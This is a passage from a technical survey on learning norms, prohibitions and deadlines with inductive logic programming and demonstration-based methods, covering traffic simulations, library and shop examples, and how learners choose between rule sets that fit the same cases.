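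It then revises the norm. First it generates candidates, using facts that appear in the traces to make each part of the norm broader or narrower. For example, it can weaken a speed limit by applying it only to trucks, raising the permitted speed or ending the restricted stretch sooner. It can also strengthen the limit by doing the reverse, or mix the two kinds of change. Then it picks the candidate with the highest accuracy, meaning the share of journeys that are either bad and violate the norm or good and comply with it. It uses this shortcut because an exact search for a perfect norm soon becomes infeasible.

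The experiment ran 100 simulations of 1,500 vehicles each. Each simulation started with a randomly chosen speed limit that a quarter of the drivers ignored. The original limits had an average accuracy of 54%. Weakening them raised the average to 56%, strengthening them raised it to 75%, and mixed revisions raised it to 78%. The table shows how accurate the mixed revisions were on new journeys.

| Journeys used for the test | Original norms | Revised norms |
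|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the journeys, kept back from the revision | 53% | 78% |
| New journeys with no norm in force | 50% | 59% |

Dell'Anna and colleagues attribute the weaker second result to overfitting. But the revised norms performed no worse on held-out journeys, so they were not simply fitted to the data used to revise them. The more likely cause is that traffic behaves differently without a speed limit. Any method that learns norms from behaviour under existing norms faces this problem, because a revised norm will change the behaviour that justified it.

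Dell'Anna and colleagues discuss a hypothetical case in which the original limit is so strict that it causes a traffic jam. Every driver obeys the limit, so the program's data contain only compliant journeys, all of them bad. The program can therefore only propose stricter norms, when the remedy is a higher limit. To avoid this, they suggest collecting data under several norms, or under none.

The program could also make only small changes to a speed limit in each revision, because it considered only the eight recorded speeds nearest to the current limit to keep the search manageable. A limit of 10 km/h, for example, might not reach 30 km/h in one revision. Repeating the revision did not improve accuracy in the experiments. The program also handles only prohibitions. Dell'Anna and colleagues expect that adding obligations would be straightforward, but obligations would reintroduce the problem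 of logs that end too soon.

### Which steps have been combined?

To learn the shop's payment rule from its log, a system needs to learn a norm, work out a numerical time limit and get new cases right. Each learner in this section does part of this.

| Work | What it learns | Timing it can learn | Test on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riguzzi, screening | norms, by ILP | next step, or later | none reported |
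| Katzouris and colleagues | event definitions, by ILP | changes within a window or between two steps | yes |
| Meli and colleagues | task dynamics, by ILP | delays of any length | simulated scenarios |
| Dell’Anna and colleagues | prohibitions, without ILP | until the agent reaches a given state | yes |

Riguzzi's screening experiment comes closest, since it combines ILP, labelled histories and an obligation to act by a certain step. The institutions of Corapi and colleagues can also contain obligations with deadlines, but the file-sharing repairs changed only rules about permissions and about which events count as other events. No ILP system in these experiments learned the length of a deadline from examples of people meeting and missing it. These elements look compatible, and the shop example suggests that learning a deadline would not be hard if the log included enough payments near the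 limit.

### Duties that arise from a breach

Many real deadlines involve more than a time limit. A late payer may owe a fee, a court may extend the time, and some duties require continuous effort instead of a single act. In *Modeling Obligations with Event-Calculus*, Hashmi, Governatori and Wynn (2014) find shortcomings in the standard event calculus for representing obligations and propose an extension that covers several types of obligation.

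*Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) combines deontic and temporal operators in a logic that underlies answer set programming (ASP). It distinguishes three kinds of obligation. A *punctual* obligation is due at once, a *maintenance* obligation must be kept up until a deadline, and an *achievement* obligation must be met once before a deadline. The kind of obligation affects the number of violations. Someone who must stay in quarantine until a negative test, a maintenance obligation, commits three violations by going out on three days. A customer who misses a payment deadline, an achievement obligation, commits only one, however many days passed before the deadline.

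The logic gets these counts right by using a repeater, which carries a norm from one step to the next until a stopping condition is met or another rule cancels the norm. For a maintenance obligation, the repeater creates a new duty at every step. For an achievement obligation, it creates a duty only at the step when the person performs the act or the deadline arrives, so there is exactly one fulfilment or one violation.

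A breach can then trigger further norms. In the quarantine example, anyone who breaks quarantine must pay a fine by the end of the month and must not report being in quarantine while breaking it. The second norm can lead to a dilemma. Suppose someone tests positive while in quarantine and so must report the quarantine before testing negative. They put it off, go out and are still out when the negative test arrives. They are then both obliged to report and forbidden to. Standard deontic logic treats this as a contradiction. Soldà and colleagues allow it as long as the record shows whether the person reported, since either way the person has violated one of the two norms.

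Their paper is about representing norms, not learning them. It shows how to translate the logic into programs that existing ASP solvers can run, and leaves the implementation for later. A simple duty that arises from a breach needs only one more rule in the shop's program:

```
initiatedAt(must_pay_fee(N),T) :- violation(N,T).
```

Learning this rule would require different labels from those that Riguzzi and Dell'Anna and colleagues use. If each history is labeled only as compliant or non-compliant, a late customer who pays the fee gets the same non-compliant label as one who doesn't, so the learner can't tell from the labels that the fee matters. If the shop instead labels the customer who pays the fee compliant, the learner may conclude that customers can choose between paying on time and paying late with a fee. That rule would classify the histories correctly, but it would treat the fee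 as the price of a permitted option rather than a penalty for a violation. To preserve this distinction, the labels have to mark each violation at the step where it occurs, as in the use cases of Corapi and colleagues.

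## Can prohibitions be learned by watching how experts behave?

The deadline learners needed someone to label each history as good or bad. Often the only data available are unlabelled records of competent people at work. If those people obey the rules, the records contain no violations, so an ILP system has positive examples but no negative ones. A hypothesis that prohibits nothing then fits the records perfectly.

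One way to get negative examples is to look for actions an agent avoids. If the agent has a known goal and keeps avoiding a more efficient way to reach it, a prohibition may be the reason.

Suppose visitors can reach the library's reading room through the staff office, which is the shortest route, through the main hall, or through the courtyard, which is the longest. Someone who cared only about distance would choose the office with probability 0.6, the hall with 0.3 and the courtyard with 0.1. Ten visitors in a row go through the hall. With no prohibition, the probability of this is 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.000006. If the office is forbidden, the probability of choosing the hall rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, and the probability of ten such visits in a row is about 0.056, more than 9,000 times higher. Forbidding the courtyard instead would only nearly triple the original probability, so the office is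 the best candidate for a prohibition.

### From a missing action to a rule

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) combines this kind of reasoning with ILP. The article is also a chapter of Baert's doctoral thesis, *Learning Symbolic Representations from Demonstration for Interpretable Agent Behavior* (2025).

The method represents the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. A *constrained* decision process removes some actions in some states. For example, a car at a red light can no longer go forward. If a state loses all its actions, the process also removes any action that could lead there, because the agent would get stuck.

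The learner receives the unconstrained process, the experts' traces, background knowledge and mode declarations. It then repeats four steps:

1. Work out how an agent would behave if nothing were forbidden. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a state where an observed trace ended and 0 otherwise. Each possible trace has a probability proportional to e^R, where R is its total reward.
2. Calculate how often this agent would take each action in each state, and pick the most frequent combination that never occurs in the experts' traces. This is the new candidate constraint.
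3. Give the candidates to ILASP as negative examples and the experts' actions as positive ones. ILASP looks for general rules that exclude the candidates and none of the experts' actions.
4. Remove every action that the rules exclude and return to step 1. The designer sets the number of rounds.

The second step is the library calculation on a larger scale. Baert and colleagues introduced the generalization, but they took this step from Scobee and Sastry, who added one forbidden action at a time.

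The Tower of Hanoi is a simple illustration. A player has to move a stack of three disks to another peg without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. An agent that didn't know this rule could finish in five moves instead of seven by briefly resting the middle disk on the smallest. The experts never do this, so the position becomes a candidate, and ILASP generalizes it:

```
:- V1 < V2, on(V1,V2).
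```

A rule without a head excludes any situation that meets all its conditions. Lower numbers stand for larger disks, so this rule excludes every position with a larger disk on a smaller one.

### Two simulated junctions

The main experiments used the traffic simulator SUMO, with its built-in driving program as the expert. They covered two junctions, one with traffic lights and two-way traffic, and one with one-way roads where cars had to give way to traffic from the right. On a five-by-five grid, a car could move in any of four directions or stay still.

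The learner found 13 rules for the first junction and seven for the second. Here are four of them:

```
:- not onRoad(V) : dir(V).
:- beforeJunction(west), go(east), tls1.
:- carOnTheRight, not go(zero).
:- go(west).
```

The first rule forbids a car from being off the road. The second forbids it from entering the junction from the west when its light is red, and three similar rules cover the other approaches. The third requires a car to wait when another is coming from the right. The fourth is correct only because no road at the second junction runs west. On an ordinary two-way street, it would forbid legal driving. The learner cannot tell from the traces whether a pattern comes from a rule of the road or from the layout of the map.

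Baert and colleagues then gave the rules to agents that learned to drive by Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method. Each agent received a penalty for its distance from the goal and a larger one for breaking a traffic rule. Some agents started with no prior knowledge, some had the candidate constraints from the second step but no general rules, and some had the learned rules. The table shows the probability that an agent broke at least one traffic rule, averaged over 400 agents.

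| Prior knowledge | Lights, during training | Lights, after training | Priority, during training | Priority, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 3.6% | 13% | 0.43% |
| Candidates only | 25% | 1.1% | 9% | 0.36% |
| Learned rules | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A list of individual candidates helped only a little, so most of the benefit came from generalization. The rules also worked at a third junction that combined features of the first two, once someone had redefined where its roads were. Agents with both sets of rules committed no violations there. Agents with only the priority rules had to learn the red-light rule from penalties. They broke a rule with probability 0.4% during training and never afterwards. For agents that started with no rules, the probability was 22% during training and 2.4% afterwards.

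Baert and colleagues describe the zeros as a guarantee, but that guarantee depends on the rules being correct. With too few traces, the rules forbid too much. If every observed car arrives on green, the learner may produce a rule that forbids cars from being in front of a red light at all. Later rounds cannot correct this mistake, because the published algorithm turns everything that one round's rules exclude into a negative example for the next.

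The method also assumes that the experts never break a rule. If one car runs a red light, that action becomes a positive example, which ILASP must not exclude. A lawful exception would have the same effect, such as the one Baert mentions in the thesis for ambulances, which may run red lights in an emergency. The vocabulary in these experiments does not distinguish ambulances from other cars, so a single emergency run could prevent the learner from finding the red-light rule for that approach. Adding a condition for ambulances would help, but Baert points out that such exceptions are hard to learn because they are rare.

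A follow-up by Baert, Leroux and Simoens, *Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration*, tolerates some demonstrators ignoring the prohibition. It replaces ILP with a neural network whose weights translate into a logical rule, and it works with continuous positions instead of grid cells. In a test with one forbidden area, the overlap between the learned area and the true one (1 would be perfect) was 0.86 when every demonstrator complied. It fell to 0.81, 0.67 and 0.40 when 10%, 20% and 30% of them did not. Baert and colleagues consider the method effective up to 20%, which is generous, since the learned rule at that level already forbids a noticeably larger area than with full compliance.

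### Symplex and the pothole

Hard constraints cause problems when two rules conflict. *Symplex* (Deane and Ray, 2025) turns learned rules into penalties instead. A deep Q-learner uses a neural network to estimate the long-term value of each action. When the action it rates highest is one that no expert takes, ACUITY, an interactive ILP system, generalizes that action into a rule. Actions that the rule covers then reduce the Q-learner's reward, and the cycle repeats. The newest rules carry the largest penalties.

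In a SUMO case study, Symplex learned these two rules, among others:

```
invalid(A) :- at(A,B,C), go(A,D), move(B,C,D,E,F),
              not onRoad(E,F).
invalid(A) :- at(A,B,C), go(A,D), atJunction(B,C,D),
              traffic_light(A,red).
```

A stands for a state together with an action. The first rule covers a car at (B,C) whose move in direction D would take it to (E,F), which is off the road. The second covers entering a junction on red. Because the direction is a variable, this one rule covers the same cases as the four red-light rules that Baert and colleagues' system learned.

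Deane and Ray then added a pothole that blocks the road to the north, along with expert traces on a larger grid. To get past it, a car has to leave the road for a moment. If "stay on the road" and "keep out of the pothole" are both hard constraints, the car can never reach its goal. Symplex learns a further rule:

```
invalid(A) :- at(A,B,C), beforePothole(B,C,D), not go(A,D).
```

Deane and Ray explain that this rule keeps the car out of the pothole, so D must be the direction of the detour. Leaving the road still incurs a penalty, but a smaller one than breaking the new rule. With invented penalties of 5 for each step off the road and 20 for the pothole, a detour with two steps off the road has a total penalty of 10 and is the better choice.

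The exception exists only in the penalties. The learned program still classifies the detour as invalid, so a reader finds two conflicting rules and needs the penalties to know which one prevails. The ranking also depends on the order of learning. If Symplex had learned about the pothole first, the rule to stay on the road would carry the larger penalty, and driving into the hole might be the car's better option. Deane and Ray suggest that a user could ask ACUITY for a road rule that contains the exception, which would make the program easier to read.

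*Symplex* is a three-page abstract with one small case study. It reports no accuracy, violation rates or training times, so the pothole example illustrates how penalties can settle a conflict but doesn't show how reliably the system learns those penalties.

### Learning prohibitions without ILP

The rules in both systems apply to one state and one action at a time, so they can't directly express a prohibition that depends on what happened earlier. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) learns such prohibitions with temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. A genetic algorithm recombines and mutates formulas to find one satisfied by every demonstration and violated by as many of the learning agent's own traces as possible. The agent then learns to maximize reward while obeying the formula, and its new traces go into the next search.

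In one simulated task, the demonstrators always avoided red areas, and they avoided blue areas until they had reached a green one. From 20 demonstrations, ILCL found a nearly equivalent formula, with a minimum distance from red of 0.205 instead of 0.2. In new environments, it broke the hidden rules less often than five rival methods, almost all of which broke them in more than 85% of traces. Its violation rate reached 63% when fitting a peg into a tilted hole, although most of the violations were slight. Cho and colleagues attribute this partly to the agent's learning method, which can allow small violations in exchange for a higher reward. They also gave every method the features on which the hidden rules depended, so they chose the vocabulary in advance, as designers of mode declarations do.

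Oren and Meneguzzi's plan-recognition method makes the same inference, but from every available step that agents avoid, not just the one an unconstrained agent would take most often. It also ties each norm to a task (for example, not passing through London *while travelling to another city*) and does not generalize from London to other places.

Their extension for imperfect compliance keeps two counts for each possible prohibition. The first goes up when an agent avoids a step that an alternative plan contains, and the second goes up when an agent takes that step. The program accepts the prohibition if the first count divided by the second exceeds a threshold. Suppose the planner finds one alternative route through London for each of 95 trips that avoid the city, and five other trips go through it. The ratio is 19, so with a threshold of 10 the program would still accept the prohibition.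 The matching test for obligations doesn't work as printed, because the algorithm never increases the count against an obligation. Any step that someone takes even once can therefore pass as obligatory.

Oren and Meneguzzi leave a detailed evaluation to future work, but they identify several sources of false alarms. For example, if the only streets leading to a square are closed to traffic, the square will look prohibited too. They regard this error as harmless because law-abiding drivers can't get there anyway, but it would matter if one of the streets reopened.

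### When avoidance is only a habit

Now suppose the library's staff office is open to everyone. Regular visitors use the main hall out of habit, and newcomers don't know that the office has a second door. The records are the same as before, so the learner again infers a prohibition, and ILP may extend it to every staff office in the building.

More data of the same kind would make the problem worse. Each additional visitor who takes the hall multiplies the apparent evidence for the prohibition by 2.5, whatever the visitor's reason. The error comes from modelling unconstrained visitors as people who know every route and care only about distance. A better model would have to include what visitors know and are used to, which the log doesn't record.

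The traffic experiments could not expose this weakness because Baert and colleagues had the simulator generate every valid trace with equal probability. The simulated cars had no habits and, given enough traces, would use every legal option. Many human drivers, however, keep to a familiar road for years after a quicker one has opened.

A direct test would be to tell some visitors about the second door and see whether they use it. Staff reactions to people who walk through the office would also help. Without such evidence, a person should check each inferred prohibition before a robot treats it as binding. An unnecessary detour usually does little harm, but it could be disastrous if the office is the quickest way out in a fire.

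### Describing an agent trained with ethical rewards

Designers who train an agent themselves know what they rewarded, but they may not know what it has learned to do. In *Inductive Logic Programming For Transparent Alignment With Multiple Moral Values*, Veronese, Meli and colleagues (2023) use ILP to describe the behaviour of a simulated car whose rewards put pedestrians' safety first, then passengers' safety, then reaching the destination. From records of the car's behaviour, ILASP took about five seconds to find three rules, which cover about 70% of the examples. One rule makes the car move fast in a direction if, in that direction, the goal is more than one cell away and a pedestrian is more than two cells away.

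Veronese and colleagues conclude that the rules reflect the priority of pedestrians over speed. But as written, one of the three rules lets the car go fast only if there is a pedestrian ahead, and another makes it go slowly on an empty road with a distant goal. This is more likely an accident of the examples than behavior the rewards encouraged.

The researchers also used the rules to drive the car in 1,000 random scenarios. It reached its goal in fewer steps than the original agent (4.2 against 5.3 on average) and hit pedestrians about as often, but it hit obstacles an average of 0.33 times per run, while the original agent never hit any. None of the three rules mentions obstacles. Most of these collisions happened when no rule applied and the car defaulted to moving slowly. Veronese and colleagues disregard this default when they judge the rule-driven car to be better.

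In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) propose ways to evaluate such descriptions. An *activation rate* measures how well the rules for each action match what the agent does, and *feature coverage* measures how much each feature contributes to its decisions. For the simulated car, checking feature coverage would have revealed the missing obstacles before the rules were used to control it.

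## When several rule sets fit the same cases, which one does the learner choose?

A finite set of cases almost always fits more than one set of rules, a problem philosophers call *underdetermination*. The library's first three judgments left two hypotheses, one of which barred staff from borrowing novels. Every learner has some way of choosing between them, and the choice determines how the learned rules decide cases that nobody has judged.

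### Staying in lane or saving a life

In a hypothetical case, a pedestrian steps in front of a car that runs on GenEth's driving principle. The car has three options. Each option has two numbers, one for how well it keeps the car in its lane and one for how well it prevents harm. The options are equal on all other duties.

- a: drive on in the same lane (1, −2)
- b: swerve into the empty lane alongside (−1, 2)
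- c: brake in the same lane, which prevents some of the harm (1, 1)

Anderson and Anderson do not discuss this example, but anyone can check it against the five disjuncts they printed.

| Comparison | Δlane | Δharm | Preferable? | Disjunct that applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 2 | −4 | yes | Δlane ≥ 1 |
| b over a | −2 | 4 | yes | Δharm ≥ 1 |
| b over c | −2 | 1 | yes | Δharm ≥ 1 |
| c over b | 2 | −1 | yes | Δlane ≥ 1 |
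| c over a | 0 | 3 | yes | Δharm ≥ 1 |
| a over c | 0 | −3 | no | none |

Under the principle, hitting the pedestrian and swerving around her are each preferable to the other, so staying in lane ties with preventing serious harm. The preference relation also isn't transitive, because a is preferable to b and b to c, but a is not preferable to c.

This matters because Anderson and Anderson want machines to sort their options into tiers of equal preference. Since a ties with b and b ties with c, all three belong in one tier, yet c is better than a. A simple sorting program that starts with the list a, b, c and compares neighbours would swap neither pair and leave a at the top.

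The two actions differ on lane-keeping in only one of the six training cases, that of the weaving driver, and in that case they do equally well at preventing harm. The training cases therefore fit principles that resolve the conflict between lane-keeping and preventing harm in opposite ways.

| Principle | Preferable option |
|---|---|
| As printed | a over b, and b over a |
| With Δharm ≥ 0 added to the lane disjunct | b |
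| With Δlane ≥ 0 added to the harm disjunct | a |

All three principles give the right verdict in every training case. Changing only the bounds in the lane disjunct yields 250 principles that do. GenEth produces the printed one because it keeps its bounds as low as the negative cases allow. Adding the pedestrian as a seventh case would help, but the lowest bound that excludes the wrong verdict is Δharm ≥ −3, so a slightly less serious harm would still tie with staying in lane.

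### Five ways to choose a rule about fines

A smaller example makes it easier to compare the preferences that learners use. The librarian has judged three loans:

| Case | Late? | Reminder sent? | Adult? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | fine |
| 2 | yes | no | no | no fine |
| 3 | no | no | yes | no fine |

The language bias allows the conditions `late`, `reminded` and `adult`, without negation. That makes eight possible rules, three of which wrongly cover case 2 or case 3. Each of the other five fits all the cases, and so does any combination of them, so 31 hypotheses fit.

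Dana, another adult, returned a book late and never got a reminder. Eli, also an adult, returned a book on time, the day after the library sent a courtesy reminder.

| Preference | Conditions for a fine | Dana | Eli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most general | `reminded`; or `late, adult` | fine | fine |
| Most specific | `late, reminded, adult` | no fine | no fine |
| Fewest literals | `reminded` | no fine | fine |
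| Fewest changes to "fine every late return" | `late, reminded`; or else `late, adult` | depends on the repair | no fine |
| Shortest description of rules and errors | no rule | no fine | no fine |

The most general hypothesis applies the fine to as many people as possible without contradicting a verdict, while the most specific one applies it only to people whose loans match case 1 in every respect.

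A literal is the head of a rule or one of its conditions. The hypothesis with the fewest literals implies that Eli, who has done nothing wrong, should be fined. It relies on a reminder, which happens to distinguish the fined borrower from the others in the three cases.

The fewest-changes preference, which Corapi and colleagues use, protects Eli because it keeps the old requirement that the book be late. However, adding `reminded` and adding `adult` are equally small repairs, and they give different results for Dana. Corapi and colleagues note that a designer can also weight the steps differently or define new ones. In their file-sharing example, counting a variable correction as one step and a condition deletion as two could have prevented the absurd repair, because the sensible repair would have had the smaller distance.

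The last preference allows errors but charges for them. Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning MDL Logic Programs from Noisy Data*, apply it to examples that may contain mistakes. MDL stands for minimal description length, and the usual cost of a hypothesis H is

cost(H) = literals in H + positive examples missed + negative examples covered.

A rule that fines everyone who received a reminder scores 2, one for the head and one for its single condition. Having no rule scores only 1, for missing case 1. The learner picks the lower score, so it fines nobody. The librarian would have to judge three loans like case 1 before the rule scored lower than having no rule.

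### Measuring length

Even "shortest" has no fixed meaning. With the default settings in *Best-Effort Inductive Logic Programming via Fine-grained Cost-based Hypothesis Generation* (2017), a plain condition counts as 1 and a negated one counts as 2. Since `not` is the usual way to write an exception, these settings favour rules without exceptions before the learner has seen any cases.

Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length*, measure length in bits. They imagine sending a message that states the rule and then lists the examples, in a code that uses fewer bits for likely items. In their worked example, the message for a rule that gets two of three examples right is 17.5 bits long, with 12.1 for the rule and 5.4 for the examples. A condition takes fewer bits if it appears in more of the background facts. It takes 2 bits if it makes up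 a quarter of the facts and 6 if it makes up a sixty-fourth. Exceptions again add a lot of length, because they usually depend on something rare.

The preference for common conditions improved accuracy by about 7 percentage points when the learner had a single example, but made no significant difference when it had five or more.

Sharma and colleagues' measure also penalizes broad rules, which matters when a library has records only of breaches. With the simpler cost function, the learner would then accept a rule that prohibits everything, because the rule is short and contradicts no example. Under their measure, the message must also identify the recorded breaches among all the acts that the rule prohibits. Identifying five acts among 100 takes about 26 bits, but among ten it takes only 8, so a narrower rule can give a shorter message even if it needs several extra conditions. With only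 positive examples, an approximate version of the measure was about 9 points more accurate than the simpler cost function.

### Which preference predicts best?

Hocquette and Cropper (2026), in *An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming*, compared seven preferences on more than 1,000 tasks from 25 domains, including drug design, chess endgames and text editing. They used Popper, an ILP system that is guaranteed to find a hypothesis with the lowest cost under a given preference. Differences in accuracy therefore came from the preferences, whereas earlier comparisons had not separated the effect of the preference from the quality of the search.

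| What the learner minimizes | Domains in which it ranked first or tied for first | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, then length | 15 | 87% |
| Errors plus length (description length) | 10 | 83% |
| Errors only | 7 | 88% |

No preference was always best, and the results depended heavily on the number of examples. Minimizing description length did best with more than 100 positive examples. With fewer than ten, it did significantly worse than the others and sometimes learned nothing, as in the library example. The worked examples in machine ethics also have fewer than ten. GenEth's driving principle comes from six positive cases, and the chatbot's rule about health claims comes from two.

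The other four preferences give one kind of error strict priority over the other. With fewer than 100 positive examples, the most accurate of these first minimized missed positives. For a prohibition, a missed positive is a breach that goes undetected, and a covered negative is a permitted act that the rule wrongly prohibits. Criminal courts usually consider the second mistake worse, while someone writing safety rules for a hospital pharmacy might worry more about the first. Overall accuracy counts both mistakes equally, so it cannot determine which one matters more.

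Hocquette and Cropper suggest studying cost functions that weight false positives and false negatives differently. *HyDI* (2026), a system tested on classifying chemicals, uses such weights to generate a range of hypotheses and then selects the best. A learner of norms could use them too, but someone would have to decide how many missed breaches are as bad as one false accusation.

None of the 25 domains concerns ethics or law. The closest is a set of 340 tasks in which the learner infers the rules of games from records of play. People design games so that players can learn the rules.

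### How background knowledge changes the choice

The file-sharing learner could exempt Charlie because its background knowledge included the predicate `isVIP`. Without it, a learner that may use constants could name him instead:

```
terminated(perm(myDownload(X,B2)),I) :-
    occurred(myDownload(X,B),I), X != charlie.
```

This rule fits the use case as well as the VIP rule does. But it would not exempt the next VIP who joins, and Charlie would stay exempt after losing his status. By default, the mode declarations of Corapi and colleagues allow only variables in these positions, so their learner could not produce a rule that names Charlie. It would fail unless it found some accidental difference between him and Alice.

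A designer can also exclude a rule by leaving it off the list of candidates. In a task that Law and colleagues use to explain ILP, the background knowledge contains a sparrow, which flies, and a penguin, which doesn't. Of the four candidate rules, only "birds fly unless they are penguins" fits. "Sparrows fly" would also fit and has one fewer condition, but it isn't on the list.

The two rules give different results for eagles, and the same problem arises with norms. If a hospital ward admits a nurse and turns away a visitor, the rule could be to admit everyone except visitors or to admit only nurses. An electrician can enter under the first rule but not under the second. A basic question about any institution is whether people may do whatever nobody has forbidden or only what somebody has allowed. Here the list of candidates could settle that question by accident.

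Fixed rules in the background knowledge narrow the choice more openly. The library could add a constraint that nobody pays a fine for returning a book on time:

```
:- fine(L), not late(L).
```

If Eli's loan is among the background facts, the learner must now reject any hypothesis under which he is fined, even though nobody has judged his case. This eliminates two of the five rules, `reminded` and `reminded, adult`. The two shortest remaining rules both require lateness but still give different results for Dana.

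Vocabulary also affects the length of a rule. If the background knowledge defines `careless(L)` as a late return by an adult, then "fine careless borrowers" is as short as "fine borrowers who got a reminder". Naming a distinction shortens the rules that use it, so a preference for short rules partly reflects the designer's choice of concepts.

### Do simple rules generalize better?

The standard argument for simple rules is that they are less likely to fit by luck. A rule that is wrong in a tenth of all situations has a 0.9ᵐ probability of fitting m randomly chosen cases, which is 53% for six cases but less than 0.003% for 100. If N candidates are all this inaccurate, about N × 0.9ᵐ of them should fit by chance.

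Dovier and colleagues produced lists of 21 and 93,996 candidate rules, which illustrate how much the number of candidates, N, matters. If every candidate were wrong a tenth of the time and the learner had 100 cases, the expected number that fit every case by chance would be 0.0006 for the shorter list and 2.5 for the longer one. There are far fewer short rules than long ones, so a short rule that fits is less likely to fit by chance.

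But this protection comes from considering few candidates. A designer who listed 21 long rules would get the same benefit. Hocquette and Cropper cite work by Zahálka and Železný that reaches a similar conclusion, that overfitting depends on how many hypotheses the learner tests, not on how complex they are. The calculation also assumes that the cases are a random sample of the situations where the rule will be used. Ethicists usually choose cases because they are instructive. Six such cases may be more informative than six random ones, but the formula doesn't apply to them.

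In the experiments, breaking ties between equally accurate hypotheses by length had a significant effect on synthetic data, where it usually helped, but not on real-world data. When the learner otherwise minimized only errors, breaking ties this way raised accuracy by 1% on Zendo, a game in which players guess a secret rule, and lowered it by 4% on data about Alzheimer's drugs. Hocquette and Cropper suggest that a preference for simplicity suits synthetic datasets because people often build them around simple rules.

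Many norms have long lists of exceptions, and description length handles rare exceptions badly. Suppose a library fines late returns but excuses borrowers who were in hospital. Adding `not in_hospital` to the rule adds 1 to its length and removes one error for each such borrower. With one such borrower, the two versions tie, so the learner needs at least two before it chooses the rule with the exception. If a negated condition adds 2, it needs at least three.

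Law and colleagues defend this kind of trade-off by arguing that a few examples that need a much more complex rule may well be mislabelled. This makes sense for a large set of hastily labelled cases. But an ethicist who includes the case of a driver rushing to hospital has probably thought harder about it than about the ordinary cases, and a cost function that counts errors gives it no extra weight.

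The objection from exceptions is weaker than it looks, because a long list of exceptions can arise when the learner's vocabulary lacks a concept that covers them all. A library that excuses borrowers who are in hospital, bereaved or cut off by a flood may have just one exception, for people who could not reasonably return the book. A rule with that concept is shorter than the list, and it also covers a borrower stranded by a rail strike. Other lists have no common reason. Many tax exemptions result from political bargaining, and a learner that looked for a single principle behind them would get the law wrong.

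On this evidence, a learner can reasonably choose the shortest rule that fits every trusted verdict, but getting a shorter rule is a poor reason to overrule a trusted verdict.

### What simplicity can justify in ethics

Hocquette and Cropper repeat a distinction that the computer scientist Pedro Domingos drew in 1999 between two versions of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. In the first, if two hypotheses will be equally accurate on new cases, we should choose the simpler because simplicity is desirable in itself. In the second, if two hypotheses fit the training cases equally well, we should choose the simpler because it will probably be more accurate on new cases. Most researchers accept the first version, but Hocquette and Cropper describe the second as generally incorrect.

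The first version carries over well to norms. People can remember a short rule, predict how it will apply to them and notice when an official misapplies it. Extra conditions also raise a moral concern, because each one treats some people differently from others. If the library fines adults but not children, it owes the adults a reason. A learner that adds `adult` only when it needs the condition to fit the verdicts avoids making that distinction without cause.

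The second version is harder to defend. GenEth's lane disjunct has a single condition, and adding a bound on harm would make it longer and less general. A preference for shorter rules and a preference for more general rules therefore both favour the version that ranks staying in lane equally with saving a pedestrian's life. An ethicist who rejects that version does so because saving a life matters more than staying in lane, however many conditions the rule needs.

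A university or library has good reason to prefer the rule set that changes its existing rules least. People have made plans around those rules, which were adopted by someone with the authority to do so. This doesn't show that the old rules were right, and it doesn't apply when an ethicist is building a principle from scratch.

A learner can also keep several hypotheses. *Symbolic Snapshot Ensembles* (2025) describes a method that combines the hypotheses found during a search, weights them by description length and improves accuracy by 4%. The drawback of a weighted vote for norms is that Dana could receive a fine that no single rule explains. It would be better to find the loans on which the hypotheses disagree and ask the librarian about them before anyone has to pay.

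## Which cases should the learner be shown?

A library may have records of thousands of loans, but most of them can't help a learner choose between the rules it is still considering. Suppose the library has decided that only late returns can lead to a fine. Two of the rules that fit the librarian's verdicts are:

```
fine(L) :- late(L), reminded(L).
fine(L) :- late(L), adult(L).
```

Three yes-or-no features make eight kinds of loan.

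| Late? | Reminder sent? | Adult? | Reminder rule | Adult rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | fine | fine |
| yes | yes | no | fine | no fine |
| yes | no | yes | no fine | fine |
| yes | no | no | no fine | no fine |
| no (four kinds) | either | either | no fine | no fine |

The rules agree on six kinds of loan and differ on two. Dana, the adult who was late and got no reminder, has a loan of one of the two kinds on which they differ. If the librarian would fine Dana, the reminder rule is wrong; otherwise, the adult rule is wrong.

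Typical loans are much less useful. If the two informative kinds make up 2% of all loans, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing neither. The librarian would then have judged 50 loans without helping the learner choose.

Ruling out one candidate rule doesn't prove the other. A librarian who fines Dana, an adult who returned a book late, may fine all such adults and nobody else, or may also fine children who return books late after a reminder. Asking whether the librarian would fine such a child distinguishes these two rules.

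| | Librarian fines the child | Librarian does not fine the child |
|---|---|---|
| **Librarian fines Dana** | late, and either adult or reminded | late and adult |
| **Librarian does not fine Dana** | late and reminded | late, reminded and adult |

Two answers are enough to separate four hypotheses. In the best case, each answer halves the list, so ten questions could separate 1,024.

### Facts that separate hypotheses

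Abdul Sattar and Randy Goebel call a fact a *crucial literal* when one hypothesis predicts that it is true and a rival predicts that it is false. For the two rules above, `fine(dana)` is crucial, but `fine(eli)` is not, because Eli returned a book on time and both rules predict no fine.

*Explanation and Prediction* describes Theorist, an early reasoning system that can propose observations to narrow down its explanations. The paper also gives an example of an observation that would not help. Someone finds the grass cold and shiny, which could be due to rain or a sprinkler. Both explanations predict wet shoes, so checking the shoes would not distinguish between them.

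Software testers also have to choose which cases to use. In *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning*, Bergadano and Gunetti start with a program and a set of alternatives, and use inductive learning to generate test cases that distinguish the program from every alternative. We could apply the same standard to norms and say that a norm has enough cases when every allowed hypothesis that disagrees with it on some case gets at least one recorded verdict wrong.

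### Asking the designer about a repair

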